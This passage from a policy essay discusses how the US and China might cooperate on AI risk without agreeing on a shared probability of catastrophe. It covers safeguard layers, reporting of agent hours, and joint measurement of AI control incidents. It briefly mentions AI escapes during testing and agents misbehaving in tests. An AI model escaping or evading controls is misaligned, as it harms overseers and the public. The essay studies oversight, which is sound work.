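Both camps assume that a common estimate is worth having. Others think states can do without one. They can draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's theory of "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, judges with different philosophies can support the same ruling, and governments with very different ideas about human nature adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

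In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI researchers, arguing that those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about future catastrophes could support the same policies for different reasons. They say such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and some practical problem is urgent. The argument for states would add a third premise, that both sides want some of the same measures despite their different estimates.

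All three premises hold for some AI measures. States A and B won't soon resolve a hundredfold disagreement about an event without precedent. Stolen model weights are an urgent problem, and a warning about them is worth sending whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. Biden and Xi also didn't need a shared probability to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, partly because the promise was close to a yes-or-no matter.

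Most safety rules can be made more or less strict, and the theory doesn't determine how strict they should be. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. Suppose each additional layer of safeguards costs $300 million a year and halves the remaining risk. State A starts with an expected loss of $100 billion a year, and State B with $1 billion.

| Layer | Yearly saving by State A's estimate | Yearly saving by State B's estimate |
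|---|---|---|
| First | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Second | $25 billion | $250 million |
| Eighth | $390 million | $4 million |
| Ninth | $195 million | $2 million |

State A wants eight layers and State B wants one. They can agree on the first layer now without discussing probabilities, but they disagree about the other seven because they disagree about risk. They could bargain and settle on four, much as governments bargained over sulphur cuts. That might be better than nothing, but neither state would have a reason to think four was right, and each would want to reopen the deal when its costs or fears changed.

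Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has established their limits, and that a premature one can cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. In the worst case, the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, which hides the dispute without producing any action. They recommend tying the agreement to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. That works for choosing the tests, but states would still have to decide the passing score.

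Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander avoid this problem by asking for less. In their July 2026 commentary for Brookings, they say technical experts in the US–China talks should exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks in a few areas: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. Each government would then act as it saw fit, without making its safety measures conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls and China's open-source strategy.

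This is a sensible plan for the first meetings, since sharing a better test doesn't require a decision on how strict to be. It is less satisfactory as a permanent arrangement. If B adopts one layer of safeguards and a pathogen designed with one of B's models spreads abroad, A suffers from B's choice no matter how many layers A has adopted.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also leave more room for early steps to lead to larger agreements than their modest tone suggests. They accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue once the United States and China have restored some trust. They also take Cold War cooperation on verifying arms control as an imperfect model, and the technical work in that cooperation was meant to support treaties.

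### How to tell building from substitution early

Waiting to see whether a common estimate appears is a poor test of whether partial steps lead to one or replace it. Suppose the chance of a common estimate appearing each year is 5% if partial steps lead to one and only 1% if they replace it. The chance of seeing none after ten years is then about 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, so ten years without one would favour replacement by a factor of only 1.5. Observers need earlier signs of which is happening.

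| What to check | If the steps are building | If they are substituting |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | States begin to report how much AI use their incidents came from | Reports still contain only counts after several years |
| Disputed cases | Governments add events they first left out, such as escapes during testing | Lists grow only by events that nobody disputed |
| People | The analysts who prepare national estimates meet each other | Only diplomats and press officers attend |
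| Public statements | Officials say what the agreement doesn't cover | Officials cite the agreement when asked why there is no estimate |
| Response to evidence | States revise a factor when a joint test goes against them | States explain away every result |

The last row is the most informative. A shrinking gap between two estimates is less reliable, because a government can change its number for political reasons, and honest work can widen the gap for a while. A change in State B's estimate is better evidence if State B wrote down in advance that it would raise the estimate after several successful practice attacks, and then did so once it had seen them. Governments can fake most of the other signs fairly easily. They may also do their best work in secret, in which case outsiders would wrongly conclude that partial steps had replaced work on a common estimate.

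### Provisions that would favour building

Whatever incident format states adopt, they could also require a yearly figure for agent hours to measure exposure, just as aviation authorities report flight hours. The climate convention similarly obliged its members to compile, update and publish inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, which later negotiators relied on.

The main drawback is that reporting agent hours reveals how much computing power a country has and what it does with it. States could report the hours in broad bands, for example 100 million to 300 million. An analyst who assumed the geometric middle of that band, about 173 million, would get an incident rate wrong by at most a factor of about 1.7, which is small compared with a hundredfold disagreement. States would also have to revise the unit regularly, because a faster agent does more in an hour.

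An agreement could require its members to meet on a fixed date and answer a specific question, such as whether they can now estimate a rate from their records. Such reviews have both worked and failed under the climate convention. The convention required its members to review whether its commitments were adequate at their first conference, in 1995. They decided that the commitments were not, and opened the negotiations that led to Kyoto. A second review was due by the end of 1998, but governments couldn't agree on its conclusions and postponed the item year after year. Governments also missed the deadline in the Seoul pledge on AI thresholds.

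The Montreal Protocol has a stronger version, under which members must reassess their controls at least every four years and can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratifications. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a type of international governance built on continual revision, and Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* calls flexibility the most important feature of the climate regime. An AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year. These would take up the time of scarce experts, and a government that regretted the agreement could use each one to weaken it.

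An expiry clause ends an agreement after a few years unless its members renew it, so they have to decide whether to keep it. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile launchers for five years, to give the two governments time to negotiate something more complete. When it expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to its limits, and they signed SALT II in 1979. The clause kept the talks going, but the United States never ratified SALT II.

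Renewal also gives opponents a chance to narrow or end an agreement. The US–China agreement on science and technology, first signed in 1979, came up for renewal in 2023. The two governments extended it for short periods, then renewed it in December 2024 with a narrower scope that excludes critical and emerging technologies. An expiry clause would therefore suit an incident form or a set of capability levels, which go out of date anyway. Putting one on the emergency channel would be reckless, because the channel might lapse during a dispute, when both sides needed it.

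States could practise joint estimation on something more frequent than catastrophe, such as the rate of control incidents per million agent hours. American and Chinese teams might each write down a forecast, then run the same AI agent on the same tasks. If they logged two million agent hours and found 40 incidents, the rate would be 20 per million hours, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 27. They would also learn whose forecast was better, which they can't learn by arguing about catastrophes.

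The closest precedent comes from nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion's size. In 1988 their scientists measured one test together at each country's site. The two governments agreed on verification rules and brought the treaty into force in 1990. The experiment was not the only reason, since relations were already improving quickly for other reasons. The scientists were also measuring a physical quantity instead of a probability.

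An AI version would be much cheaper than a nuclear test. At an assumed $3 per agent hour, two million hours would cost $6 million. If the teams used an open-weight model, neither government would have to reveal its best system, though the result might not hold for more capable models. Two or three countries could do this by themselves and let others join later.

The narrow rate could also become a political substitute for a shared estimate. Officials might announce that they had measured the risk of losing control of AI, when they had measured only how often one agent misbehaved in a test. The carbon-tax experiments suggest that an easy precaution would be to state next to the rate that it does not measure how often such an incident would lead to a catastrophe, and to list the factors that the two governments still have to estimate.
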